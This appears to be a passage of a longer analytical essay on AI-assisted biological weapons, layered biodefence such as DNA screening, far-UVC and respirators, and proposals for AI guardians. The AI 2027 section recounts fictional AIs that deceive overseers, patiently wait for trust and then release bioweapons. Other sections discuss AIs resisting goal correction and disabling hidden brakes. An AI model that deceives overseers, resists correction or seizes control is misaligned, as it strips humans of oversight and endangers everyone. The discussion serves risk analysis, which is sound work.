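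## Engineered pandemics and biological defence

Doctors can't protect a billion people overnight the way a software company can repair a billion phones. Once an attacker releases a pathogen, infected people spread it without any more work from the attacker. Defenders have to notice it, identify it, develop vaccines and drugs, and get them to people one at a time. If each case infected ten others and each round of infection took five days, a single case would lead to 100 million new cases in the eighth round, after 40 days.

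Amodei concludes from this imbalance that people should expect little from biological defence. Much of the damage happens before the response unless the response is extremely fast, which it rarely is. Buterin is far more hopeful because he expects clean air and quick testing to stop an outbreak from growing. Who is right depends partly on how much AI helps an attacker and on which defences are already running when a pathogen gets out.

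### How much AI helps an attacker

In his argument about ability and motive, Amodei assumes that AI can give a novice a virologist's skill. On written tests, it more or less can. According to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94 per cent of expert virologists in early 2025 on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave such tasks to 57 people with little or no experience of complex biology. Those who could use AI were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They were also more accurate than experts working without AI on three of the four sets of questions where the researchers could compare them. AI models alone often did better still, so the novices weren't getting the best out of them. Nearly 90 per cent of participants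 said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

AI helped much less in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial so far. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, attempted tasks that together resemble building a virus. They used a harmless virus and received training only in safety and the use of AI. The researchers then randomly gave half of them access to leading AI models, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Four of the 77 people with AI finished the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

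So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a modest effect. People with AI did somewhat better on four of the five tasks, and more of them completed 21 of the 22 tracked steps. Pooling the results, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI multiplied the chance of success at a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

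Amodei writes that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The trial's range includes a doubling but not a tripling, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Five novices finished without AI, which may be more worrying than either result. However, they had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would have to obtain.

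The result surprised most experts. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked 30 forecasters with strong records, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict it. The median forecast was that 27 per cent of the novices with AI would finish. The virologists were furthest off, at 40 per cent.

The same people also estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent once they knew the result. When asked to imagine a later trial in which novices succeeded 25 per cent of the time with AI and 5 per cent without, they gave a median of 0.7 per cent. This fivefold advantage only roughly doubled their first estimate, presumably because they think other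 obstacles matter too.

Those trials used models that are well over a year old. Evidence on the newest models comes mostly from the companies that make them. As a precaution, OpenAI has treated its leading models as highly capable in biology since July 2025. Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model crosses the lower one if it can give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons, and the higher one if its help with new weapons could replace very rare experts. Anthropic treats its strongest models as past the lower threshold but short of the higher. When it released Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and thought that without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

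Anthropic's tests with trained people showed a larger effect than the novice trial did. In one test, 33 doctoral-level biologists did a written task. Those using its Mythos Preview model averaged 0.64 out of 1 and those with only the internet averaged 0.37, though none of their plans was fully workable. In September 2026, Anthropic asked specialists to rate Mythos 5.1 from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, which means the model saves an expert meaningful time. No expert has yet given any model a 4, the level of a world-leading expert. The model's first plans were often too optimistic, and some of its figures turned out to be guesses. Users who knew enough to challenge it usually caught these errors, while others kept them in their work.

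November's model improved again. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams of specialists wrote research plans with the model's help. Graders estimated the work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no plan has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agrees that the model hasn't crossed the higher threshold, but complains that nobody has said what score would cross it. He also isn't convinced that these tests would reveal a dangerous model in advance.

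So far, AI seems to help people who already know some biology more than it helps complete beginners. This is the opposite of what Amodei fears most, and mildly reassuring, since trained biologists are few and mostly have a lot to lose. But no published laboratory trial seems to have tested how much AI helps trained people, who would probably become dangerous first. A model that could catch its own errors would also remove much of the beginners' disadvantage.

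### Delaying an attack

Kevin Esvelt, the biologist who tested how cheaply people could remove an AI model's refusals, wrote *Delay, Detect, Defend* in 2022 about preparing for a future in which thousands of people could release new pandemics. Delay means keeping the necessary knowledge and materials from those people for as long as possible. Detection means finding an outbreak early, whatever the pathogen. Defence means using equipment that keeps people from catching it.

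AI companies contribute to delay by using classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous answers. Amodei says that classifiers account for close to 5 per cent of the total cost of running some of Anthropic's models. No law requires companies to keep them, so he worries that some will drop them to save money. Classifiers also interfere with useful work. *Experts warn of threats of AI bioterrorism* (Chivers, 2026) quotes a Google DeepMind researcher who points out that the information an AI uses to make a vaccine can also "create a bioweapon".

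*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic began blocking about 85 per cent fewer biology requests to its Fable 5 model, because too many of the blocked requests had been harmless. It still blocked work such as virology. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two versions of Fable 5's successor, one for everybody and a less restricted one for organisations that pass a check. Offering two versions seems a sensible compromise, although it does nothing about models that people can download and alter.

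*Anthropic report*, a physician's commentary (Gounder, 2026), discusses five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them, but Gounder stresses that it did so voluntarily.

Restricting access to materials is the other part of delay. Biologists routinely order DNA by post, and the companies that make it can check each order against known pathogens before filling it. Many do, but in an FBI-approved test by Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 36 of 38 providers filled an order containing sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. The DNA couldn't infect anyone, but the test showed that the screening was easy to get past.

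Amodei noted in January 2026 that no American federal law requires providers to screen DNA orders, and in September Gounder still counted screening as one of the gaps in the rules. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make screening compulsory.

A law would help, but even good screening is weak if each provider works alone. Suppose all 38 providers caught a dangerous order 95 per cent of the time, independently of each other. The chance that at least one of them would fill it is

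1 − 0.95^38 ≈ 0.86.

Providers therefore need to warn each other about orders they refuse, so that repeat attempts get closer scrutiny. Their screening software also has to keep up with AI's ability to design orders that evade it. Anthropic has tested whether its models can do this, and Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one pathogen out of ten. The company doubts that this score is a good indicator of whether such designs would work in reality.

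None of this stops a government, which can make its own DNA. ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) summarises a policy analysis that therefore proposes nine layers of defence. Cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but a state programme mostly has to be deterred.

### Detecting an outbreak

Doctors usually notice a new disease when patients turn up with strange symptoms, which is far too late if the pathogen spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill. Ordinary laboratory tests don't help either, because they look for known sequences. Esvelt proposes reading all the genetic material in sewage, or in swabs from air travellers, and looking for any sequence that keeps becoming more common.

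Suppose infections double every three days. A system that raises the alarm when one person in 100,000 has caught the disease does so about 20 days earlier than one that waits for one in 1,000. In a world of eight billion people, the first alarm would come at 80,000 infections and the second at 8 million.

Sequencing of this kind already runs at some airports and sewage works, but it covers a small part of the world, and a pathogen could spread widely before reaching a monitored site. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, says AI is changing how people develop such systems. In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that with enough real-time sequencing, a quiet pathogen could hardly spread worldwide undetected. He may be right, but detection helps only if people have a way to respond.

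### Air, light, masks and vaccines

Filters and ventilation remove germs from a room's air even if no one knows which germs are there. Far-UVC lamps also clean the air, using ultraviolet light of a wavelength that damages microbes but hardly penetrates the outer layer of human skin. In a 2022 experiment in a room-sized chamber, such lamps cut the bacteria in the air by more than 98 per cent.

Germicidal ultraviolet lamps may be much less effective in real buildings than in the laboratory. An Australian trial in care homes, published in 2025, recorded about a tenth fewer respiratory infections with the lamps, a difference that could have been due to chance. The lamps were in shared areas and residents could still infect each other elsewhere, so the trial is a poor test of lamps in every room. It is still a good reason not to treat a laboratory figure as a forecast.

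Respirators can be worn anywhere. American workplace rules assume that a properly fitted half-mask respirator cuts the wearer's exposure to airborne contaminants tenfold, and a full-face one fiftyfold. Rubber respirators are reusable and keep for years. Esvelt strongly emphasises such equipment for the people who supply food, water and power and keep order, because a society whose essential workers stay at home may collapse even if most people survive the disease. At an assumed $50 each, respirators for 50 million workers would cost $2.5 billion, which is little for a large country. But countries need to stockpile them before a pandemic, as the shortages of 2020 showed.

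Vaccines are the most powerful defence once they are available. Regulators approved the first Covid vaccines about 11 months after the virus's sequence was published, and several governments and vaccine makers have since adopted a target of 100 days. AI can help with design, but designing the Covid vaccines took only days, and most of the delay came from trials, manufacturing and distribution. In August 2025 the American health department cancelled about $500 million of projects on mRNA vaccines, the type that companies can redesign fastest for a new virus.

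### How the layers add up

Several measures can together stop an outbreak even if none could do so alone. If each case would infect ten others without any defences, and each layer of defence halves transmission, three layers reduce that number to 1.25, so the outbreak still grows. A fourth reduces it to 0.63, and the outbreak dies out. The table shows an outbreak of 100 cases over the following 100 days, again with five days per round.

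| Layers running from the start | People each case infects | Position after 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | Nearly everyone has caught it |
| One | 5 | Nearly everyone has caught it |
| Two | 2.5 | Most people have caught it |
| Three | 1.25 | About 8,700 new cases per round |
| Four | 0.63 | The outbreak is over |

Suppose the fourth layer is a vaccine that takes 100 days. If three layers are already running, it arrives while the outbreak is still small and can end it. If only two are running, it arrives after most people have been ill. The outcome therefore depends on which protections were installed in buildings or stored in cupboards before anyone had heard of the disease.

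Coverage matters just as much. If each layer reaches only 70 per cent of people, and different people miss different layers, each layer cuts transmission by 35 per cent instead of 50. With four layers, each case still infects 1.8 others on average, so the outbreak grows. To stop it, each of the four layers would have to reach about 88 per cent of people. If the same 30 per cent miss all four, perhaps because they live in poorer countries, each case infects 3.4 others on average, even if everyone mixes freely. If those people mostly meet one another, each case among them would infect close to the original ten.

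These numbers explain much of the disagreement between Amodei and Buterin. Amodei is thinking mainly of responses that people organise after a release, and he is right to expect little if those are the only defences. Buterin relies on measures that work before anyone knows about the pathogen, and he thinks that together they could stop even measles, one of the most contagious diseases known. Amodei's own list of promising defences includes air purification and far-UVC, and he allows that technology could eventually give defence the advantage. Their disagreement is therefore more about whether people will install these defences in time than about biology.

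For the next few years the evidence favours Amodei. Most buildings have neither the lamps nor good filters, and American screening is still voluntary. Buterin has a better case over a longer period, because AI can also help defenders. In one of Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1, biologists used the model to plan the protection of a crop from an imaginary engineered disease. Teams of general microbiologists did nearly as well as teams with plant specialists, and seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. But AI has so far helped more with planning defences than with installing them.

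Buterin hopes the risk of partial failure would deter an AI, and it might deter a government too. It wouldn't deter someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and would go ahead even if the attack killed only a hundred million.

A depiction set in 2045 can therefore reasonably claim that four layers of defence protect nearly everyone, if it says who paid for them in the poorest countries. The same claim about 2030 would be plausible only with a building programme that nobody has begun.

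### Mirror life

These calculations hold only if people catch the disease from other people and their immune systems can learn to fight it. Mirror bacteria might meet neither condition. The molecules of living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and enzymes fit only one hand. In December 2024, 38 scientists argued that bacteria built from molecules of the opposite hand could escape much of the immune system, because immune cells have to cut up an invader's proteins before they can recognise them properly. Vaccines depend on the same process. Many antibiotics would probably not fit their targets in mirror bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that normally keep bacteria in check couldn't infect or eat them.

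Such bacteria might also live in soil and water, where people could keep catching them even if nobody infected anybody else. Halving transmission between people four times would therefore not end the danger. Filters, respirators, heat and ultraviolet light should still work, because they don't depend on handedness. They could protect people indoors, but not forests or the farmland that supplies people's food.

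Later debate has mainly been about how early to stop research that could lead to mirror bacteria. At meetings in Paris and Manchester in 2025, scientists broadly agreed that nobody should create a complete mirror bacterium, but they disagreed about research on the parts, such as a mirror version of the machinery that builds proteins. Mirror molecules could make useful medicines because the body breaks them down slowly, and some chemists fear that a wide ban would end this work to prevent a remote danger. Sceptics also doubt that mirror bacteria would find enough to eat, since most food has the wrong handedness for them. The scientists behind the warning thought that enough suitable food exists, but no one can safely test this.

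Buterin's proposed defences don't cover mirror life. He thinks that it couldn't give an attacker a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see how to defend against it. A slow spread would leave more time to respond, but that time would help only if there were a way to remove a self-copying organism from the world's soil, and nobody has shown how to do this.

Delay is much more promising against mirror bacteria than against ordinary pathogens, because nobody can make a mirror bacterium today, the work would take skilled teams many years, and a fairly small number of funders and laboratories could decide not to start. Amodei worries that an AI far more capable than today's could find a much faster route and then help someone follow it. In a world with superintelligence, the agreement among scientists would have to bind everyone who can use such an AI, including people who never needed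 a funder's approval.

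## Futures policed by a single AI

Scientists can agree never to make a mirror bacterium, but somebody has to hold everyone else to it, including anyone with access to a superintelligence. Several writers would give this job to an AI guardian, an AI system with the task and the power to stop dangerous people, technologies or other AIs. It would provide both main remedies Bostrom proposed for a vulnerable world, preventive policing and global governance. It could also react within seconds, and might recognise a new kind of weapon before any person did.

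### From the Sysop to the AI Nanny

Yudkowsky called his guardian the Sysop, short for system operator, the person who runs a shared computer. According to *The Sysop and the Cassandra* (2025), a blog post by someone who was there, he presented the idea to an audience of five at a Foresight Institute conference around 2001.

Yudkowsky (2001), in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, argued for a single policing AI by criticising Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*. Most of Egan's characters are software, and they live peacefully in "polises", computers perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of minds. Yudkowsky didn't see why people would become peaceful just because they were free, immortal and rich, since one aggressor is enough to start a war. If every new superintelligence founded its own polis, most might be good, but eventually an aggressive one would appear, and it could swallow everybody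 who lacked impregnable defences.

If defences were impregnable, the ruler of a polis could create and torture trillions of minds, and nobody outside could break in to stop it. This is one of the few arguments that defensive dominance, which most hopeful writers welcome, might not be good.

The Sysop would prevent both outcomes by running underneath everything else, as an operating system does beneath the programs on a computer. With tiny machines spread across the Earth, the Sysop could see what people did with matter and would rarely need force in the ordinary sense. People could do whatever they liked with their own property, but anyone who tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house would get an "illegal operation" error. People who wanted to remain ordinary humans on Earth could do so.

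The Sysop's programmers could not overrule it. They wouldn't decide whether to have a Sysop either, because the first friendly superhuman AI would work that out from its moral principles and from facts that people may not know yet. If it concluded that no single entity could be trusted with so much power, there would be no Sysop. Yudkowsky thought that people fear power because evolution made humans prone to abuse it, and that an AI would not necessarily have this flaw. He has since become much more pessimistic and now urges a global ban on superintelligence.

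A Sysop would be one kind of singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with one highest decision-making agency that can prevent threats to its own rule. In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) also counts a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship, so singletons can differ in what they forbid, how they watch people and whether voters can overrule them. A superintelligent one might be almost undetectable in daily life and enforce only a few background conditions, such as security. All singletons can solve worldwide coordination problems, such as arms races. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that one will eventually form.

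In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) proposed a more modest AI, because nobody knew how to build one that would stay friendly while improving itself without limit. It would stop improving at a fixed level, roughly as far above humans as humans are above apes, and would keep the planet safe while people worked out how to build something better.

Goertzel would connect the Nanny to surveillance systems worldwide and give it control of robot factories, self-driving cars and a huge number of robots. It would block any technology that threatened its ability to do its job, and help abolish disease and scarcity. Within 200 years it would have to hand the world over to a more intelligent AI. Nobody could simply order it to change its goals. But it would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about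 it in advance, and it would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it was misreading its instructions.

Goertzel admitted that the idea of an AI Nanny was odious and irritated him. He compared it to government, which he also found odious but thought necessary. In *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, Goertzel (2012) added the possibility of a Nanny that holds back superintelligence forever.

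Tegmark's *Life 3.0* contains three more guardians. The **gatekeeper** has the narrowest job, preventing anyone from building a rival superintelligence while interfering as little as possible. When it detects an attempt, it discourages the researchers, then tries to distract them, and sabotages their work only if both fail. The **protector god** looks after human happiness but hides so well that many people doubt it exists. To stay hidden, it has to let some preventable suffering happen. Under the **benevolent dictator**, everybody knows that the AI enforces strict rules, but "most people view this as a good thing" (Conn 2017, *AI Aftermath Scenarios*). The rules that apply everywhere forbid harming people, making weapons and building a rival. In all three worlds, people depend on the AI's restraint because nobody is strong enough to overrule it.

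The gatekeeper would do little about pathogens. Preventing plagues isn't its job, and an AI just below the capability level it forbids could still help somebody start one.

### Core Central

*Core Central*, the prize-winning contest entry from Cambridge, describes far more of the society around its guardian AI. According to CSER, one of the two research centres behind the entry, the guardian is the largest supercomputer ever built and sits underground in Antarctica. It directs a hierarchy of other AIs called Cores, some responsible for continents and regions and others for subjects such as health. Signals travel too slowly for one machine to run everything, so the Cores work fairly independently. Most people deal only with Avatars, friendly go-betweens that work as teachers, doctors and diplomats.

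In the Future of Life Institute interview *What if global challenges led to a more centralized world?*, two of the creators explained the politics. Countries that adopt the system become visibly better off, so their neighbours follow, and by 2043 every government uses it. Companies can still offer simpler AI, perhaps with limits on misuse, but there is only one AGI. The creators worried that two AGIs, both trying to help humanity, might disagree slightly about how to do it, leaving people caught in a power struggle. Both interviewees admire Banks's Culture, although it has many Minds.

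Core Central collects a lot of data, mostly for AIs rather than people to read. The creators didn't imagine a camera in every room, and they assumed that people could probably opt out. Their world is therefore much more pleasant than Bostrom's panopticon, but someone planning to release a pathogen would have a strong reason to opt out.

The system that the creators describe uses force mostly against its own parts. If one Core went rogue, the others would remove it. The AI also founded a United Nations agency, the Preservation and Alignment Organisation, which watches for such failures with about 10,000 human staff and some of the AI's own components. The creators acknowledge that the agency can keep a well-aligned system aligned but could not have aligned it in the first place. They also accept that so much centralisation could lead to totalitarianism, and hope that people and the AI would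 keep each other in check.

That hope seems weak if the AI starts with the wrong goals, since it would have designed its own inspectors. Some people in this world want independent local AIs, even if they are less intelligent. Such AIs might provide an outside check, but they would also bring back the rivalry the single AGI was supposed to prevent.

### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. By October 2027, OpenBrain has an AI called Agent-4 that secretly pursues its own goals, and a committee has to choose between continuing to race and slowing down.

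In the race ending, Agent-4 builds a successor, Agent-5, that serves Agent-4's interests. OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public after showing that it would always refuse malicious requests, and a footnote confirms that it would. Agent-5 therefore gives terrorists no help, and the catastrophe comes from Agent-5 itself.

By 2029 the United States and China have swarms of insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them. The two countries' superintelligences then propose a peace in which both sides replace their AIs with Consensus-1, a new AI that the superintelligences will design together with the goal of helping both nations, and everyone else, flourish. International monitors watch the Americans replace the old AI on all their chips, and China does the same. The monitors can verify which AI is running but not what its goals are. Consensus-1 actually pursues a compromise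 between the goals of the two misaligned AIs that designed it.

For a while, Consensus-1 looks like an excellent guardian. Most diseases have cures, poverty ends and the world is more stable than ever. "Every week that goes by with no dramatic AI treachery" makes people trust it more. Consensus-1 waits because more power makes its victory more certain. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone, and then triggers them with a chemical spray. Drones kill the few survivors.

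In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which has to reason in English so that researchers can read any plot it makes. Safer-1 is still misaligned, but the researchers use it to develop successors that aren't. When they ask Safer-3 in February 2028 for the most dangerous thing it could do, it offers plans for making and releasing a mirror-life organism that would probably destroy the biosphere. Two months later OpenBrain has Safer-4, a full superintelligence.

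An Oversight Committee of between ten and twenty technology executives and government officials, including the president, controls these systems. Every member can read what the others ask the AI, which would make it hard for one of them to request a weapon in secret. Several other measures keep outsiders from getting the same power:

- **American rivals.** The president uses emergency powers to shut down the AGI projects of the five companies behind OpenBrain and sell it most of their computers. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent.
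- **The public.** OpenBrain releases only a smaller version of Safer-4, though it is still superhuman.
- **Other states.** The two countries make a treaty and switch to chips that can run only AIs that obey it. Another Consensus-1 enforces the treaty, and this duty overrides any later order or attempt at retraining.
- **Everyone else.** The government runs a superintelligent surveillance system that mostly limits itself to fighting real crime.

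These measures leave a gap of many months. When Safer-3 offers its plans, DeepCent's AI is nearly as capable, so it could presumably design a similar weapon. It speeds up AI research 150-fold, compared with Safer-3's 200-fold. Its successor later admits to Safer-4 that it cares nothing for China or its people. In July 2028 the successor agrees to peace in exchange for a share of the resources in space, but the treaty chips are still a minority in October. Until they outnumber the old ones, little keeps the Chinese AI from using such a weapon except its own calculation and the American cyberattacks that slow it down.

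The treaty also doesn't require anyone to find every chip. Kokotajlo and colleagues reason that AI research depends on computing power, so small hidden data centres could never catch up with the large monitored ones. That is a good argument against a secret attempt to take over the world, but a weaker one against mirror life, because a hidden group would only have to reach the level that Safer-3 reached in February 2028. The last defence would then be surveillance, which is covered in two sentences of the story.

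The committee's own position is unstable too. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect it to eventually either hand its power back to democratic institutions or use its AI to end democracy, in which case it could probably stay in power indefinitely. They describe the ending as a forecast that makes optimistic assumptions about alignment, and don't recommend it.

### What a guardian needs

A guardian that could be relied on to prevent catastrophe would have to meet five requirements:

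1. **Right goals.** It has to want what its makers meant, which may differ from what they specified. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI that learns to make humans smile and fills the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A guardian told only to prevent violent deaths might keep everyone sedated.
2. **Full sight.** If one release can kill billions, it can't afford to overlook a single laboratory.
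3. **Superior force.** It has to defeat every rival, including AIs that people build after it. This is awkward for the Nanny, which may not improve itself quickly and so has to hold everyone else back for up to 200 years. Goertzel replies that it would be like an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimpanzees.
4. **Resistance to tampering.** Anyone who could rewrite its goals would rule the world. Goertzel considers the possibility that its developers secretly make it obey them. He thinks they would hesitate, because people who suspected it might torture them for the password.
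5. **A way to correct it.** Its makers may get the goals wrong, or people may change their minds about what they want.

The last two requirements conflict, because correcting a guardian and sabotaging it both mean changing its goals. If its rightful overseers can change them, so can a thief who steals their passwords or a general who arrests them. But if nobody can, any mistake in the original goals is permanent. Goertzel imagines somebody asking what would happen if a fatal flaw came to light just after launch, when nobody could undo it, and answers only "Oops."

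The guardian may also have its own reason to resist correction. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2001 that an AI absolutely certain of its goals has a motive to resist changes to them, since a changed version would no longer pursue them. He proposed making the AI uncertain, so that it would treat its current goals as an incomplete estimate of the right ones, and what its programmers told it as evidence for improving that estimate. It would then want their corrections. But an AI that changes its goals when it hears good evidence might also change them when a clever enemy supplies false evidence.

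He also suggested a simple brake for AIs that improve themselves. For example, an AI that normally made 1,000 improvements a day would stop and call its programmers after making 50,000 that no one had checked. This could work as a hidden switch only while the AI was too simple to notice it. A more capable AI might discover that something had turned off its self-improvement and treat that as a fault to repair, so the brake would work only if the AI agreed with the reason for it.

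Dividing control among several people makes the conflict less severe. Suppose nine people hold keys to the guardian's goals. An attacker has a 10 per cent chance of winning over each of them, and each has an 80 per cent chance of approving a correction that really is needed, all independently. The result depends on how many keys a change requires:

| Keys required | Chance that an attacker gets enough | Chance that a needed correction fails |
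|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 1 in 2 million |
| 3 | 5% | 0.03% |
| 5 | 0.09% | 2% |
| 7 | 3 in a million | 26% |
| 9 | 1 in a billion | 87% |

With these invented numbers, requiring five keys protects fairly well against both dangers, so the conflict isn't hopeless. The weak point is the assumption that the nine keyholders act independently. A guardian with the wrong goals would know who they were and could probably persuade, deceive or threaten enough of them to block a correction. The safeguard also works only if the guardian obeys when the keys are turned.

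### Objections and replies

Researchers disagree about whether a limited guardian is easier to build than an unlimited one. Goertzel thinks it is much easier, because a limited guardian doesn't have to preserve its goals while rewriting itself. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon reply, according to LessWrong's *Nanny AI*, that building a safe Nanny would require solving most or all of the same problems. The requirements above mostly support their view. Forbidding rapid self-improvement removes one serious difficulty, but somebody still has to specify the goals correctly and provide a way to fix them.

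Getting the guardian into power would be dangerous as well. Goertzel accepts that either the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they do now, or somebody would have to install it without asking everyone else. Other countries would see installing it without their agreement as world conquest, and they might attack first.

The guardian would be a single point of failure. As under a worldwide surveillance state, people would have no freer country to flee to or learn from if the guardian went bad, and Bostrom adds that no other state could overtake or invade it. He suggests that a good singleton could deliberately preserve a variety of societies. The variety would help if one society stagnated, but not if the guardian protecting them all failed.

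Even a guardian that never failed might be objectionable. Some philosophers say that you are dominated whenever somebody could interfere with you at will, even if they never do. By that standard, everyone in the protector god's world is dominated, including those who doubt that it exists. Yudkowsky answers that omnipotence needn't mean meddling, which is a fair reply to people who dislike interference but doesn't address the objection to the power itself.

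The obvious response is to give the guardian a narrow mandate, and the gatekeeper's is about as narrow as possible. But a guardian that also had to prevent engineered plagues and weapons nobody has thought of would need to judge a large part of science. A mandate also limits only what the guardian is supposed to do, and the guardian would still be powerful enough to do far more.

Goertzel's AI Nanny would have an expiry date, which in theory addresses the worry about lock-in. He chose 200 years for convenience, and says people could launch the Nanny again if they hadn't solved the hard problems by then. But the Nanny itself has to carry out the handover, so the expiry date works only if the Nanny's goals are already right. To have a successor ready, it would also have to allow research into AI more powerful than itself, which is among the things it exists to control.

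Under Goertzel's rule, the human veto is the Nanny's prediction of what a strong majority would oppose, not an actual vote. A real vote would be a stronger check, but it might take too long if an attack were only hours away. Voters would also get much of their information from AI, and in the slowdown ending, OpenBrain secretly instructs its public AI to improve people's opinion of AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest better safeguards in an appendix, such as training AIs to obey the law and allowing the most powerful uses only while many people watch. These would do more to stop a president from abusing a guardian than to stop a guardian with its own plans.

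The hardest problem is telling a good guardian from a patient bad one. Suppose people give a new guardian an 80 per cent chance of being good, a 10 per cent chance of being bad and impatient, and a 10 per cent chance of being bad and patient. Enough years of good behaviour would rule out the impatient kind and raise confidence that the guardian is good to 80/90, or about 89 per cent. Further years of peace would not raise it any higher, because good and patient bad guardians behave identically until the bad one strikes. The growing trust in Consensus-1 was therefore a mistake in reasoning as well as bad luck.

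To get past 89 per cent, people would need evidence of what the guardian was thinking. The researchers in the slowdown ending get it by reading Safer-1's reasoning. Today's researchers can catch only some misbehaviour in advanced models this way, and doing so seems to be getting harder as models improve.

An author can avoid all this by assuming that the guardian is good, as hopeful depictions generally assume that their leading AIs are safe. But much more depends on the assumption here. If one company's AI is slightly misaligned, other people or AIs may notice and switch it off, whereas a guardian strong enough to do its job has already disarmed anyone who could have stopped it.

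## Futures in which many AIs police one another

The main alternative to a single guardian is a world with many capable AIs, none strong enough to defeat all the others. They would watch each other and jointly restrain any that became dangerous. They would also have to restrain people who use AI to make weapons.

*The Polarity Problem*, an essay on the EA Forum, explains why having many superintelligences might be safer than having one. If there is only one, the chance that the world is safe is roughly the chance that it is aligned. With many, people might survive even if some are misaligned, as long as enough others are aligned.

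The benefit depends on how many are enough. Suppose each AI has an 80 per cent chance of being good, independently of the others:

| What the world needs in order to be safe | Chance |
|---|---|
| One AI, which is good | 80% |
| At least five good AIs out of nine | 98% |
| At least seven out of nine | 74% |
| All nine | 13% |

Nine AIs are much safer than one if five good ones can restrain four bad ones, but far more dangerous if any bad AI can kill everyone before the others react.

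### The Culture

Banks's Culture novels are the best-known depiction of such a world. *The Digital Tech Broligarchy's Interest in Left-Wing Science Fiction* (Boucher and McAvan, 2026) quotes Hassabis calling them "the best picture of a post-AGI future", and Amodei praises the Culture's values in *Machines of Loving Grace*.

In *A few notes on The Culture*, Banks describes a society of thirty trillion people, most of whom live on enormous artificial habitats called Orbitals. An AI called a Mind often runs an Orbital, and every starship has a Mind. No Mind rules the rest. Each of the largest ships carries all the Culture's knowledge and can do anything the rest of the Culture can, so the others could manage without any one of them. Anyone can propose a referendum, and every person or machine it would affect has a vote.

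The Culture has no laws. People who behave badly stop being invited to parties. A machine called a slap-drone follows murderers to prevent them from killing again, and milder versions deal with people who are violent but have not killed. Sci Phi Journal's *Why the Culture Wins* (2017) credits Banks with seeing that a society with such drones would hardly need a criminal justice system.

Some of the policing is preventive. Most megalomaniacs in the Culture settle for elaborate games in virtual reality, but a few want their own starship and a backward planet to rule. The Culture lets them have the ship, but not an AI to fly it. Contact, its branch that deals with other civilisations, can then follow them anywhere and stop them from hurting anyone.

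The Minds are also well placed to notice crimes. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* quotes the hero of *The Player of Games* explaining that it is hard to get away with anything when everybody has a terminal, the device people use to talk to the Minds. Fetlińska (2018) writes in *The Machine Minds in Iain M. Banks's Culture Series* that a Mind controls and monitors each ship and habitat. Someone who wanted to make a plague would therefore have to do it in a home that a superintelligence runs.

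In Banks's future, AIs design other AIs to want to live, experience things and understand, but a few still develop personality problems like those of the megalomaniacs. Those few can choose a cooperative redesign, a more limited role or supervised exile. Occasionally a machine appears that would fill the galaxy with copies of itself. Banks expects cleverer AIs to deal with it by altering its software a bit and making friends with it. He doesn't consider a replicator that fights better than they do.

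In *Look to Windward* (2000), Banks gives a reason why the Minds tolerate people. As Fetlińska explains, AIs in the novels keep some of the values of the civilisation that built them. Those built without any such values almost immediately leave the material universe. This is convenient for the story because the Minds rarely have to fight a powerful AI that cares about no one. The Culture is peaceful at least as much because its Minds share similar values as because they balance each other's power.

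Outside threats are harder for this arrangement to handle. Before the Culture's war with the Idirans, its ships and habitats voted separately on whether to fight. The minority declared itself neutral, and much of it never rejoined. With no ruler, the Culture couldn't make anyone take part. It could still fight because the majority was strong enough to do so alone and had time to vote. A coalition couldn't count on either advantage if an attack took only hours.

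### Where the Minds fail

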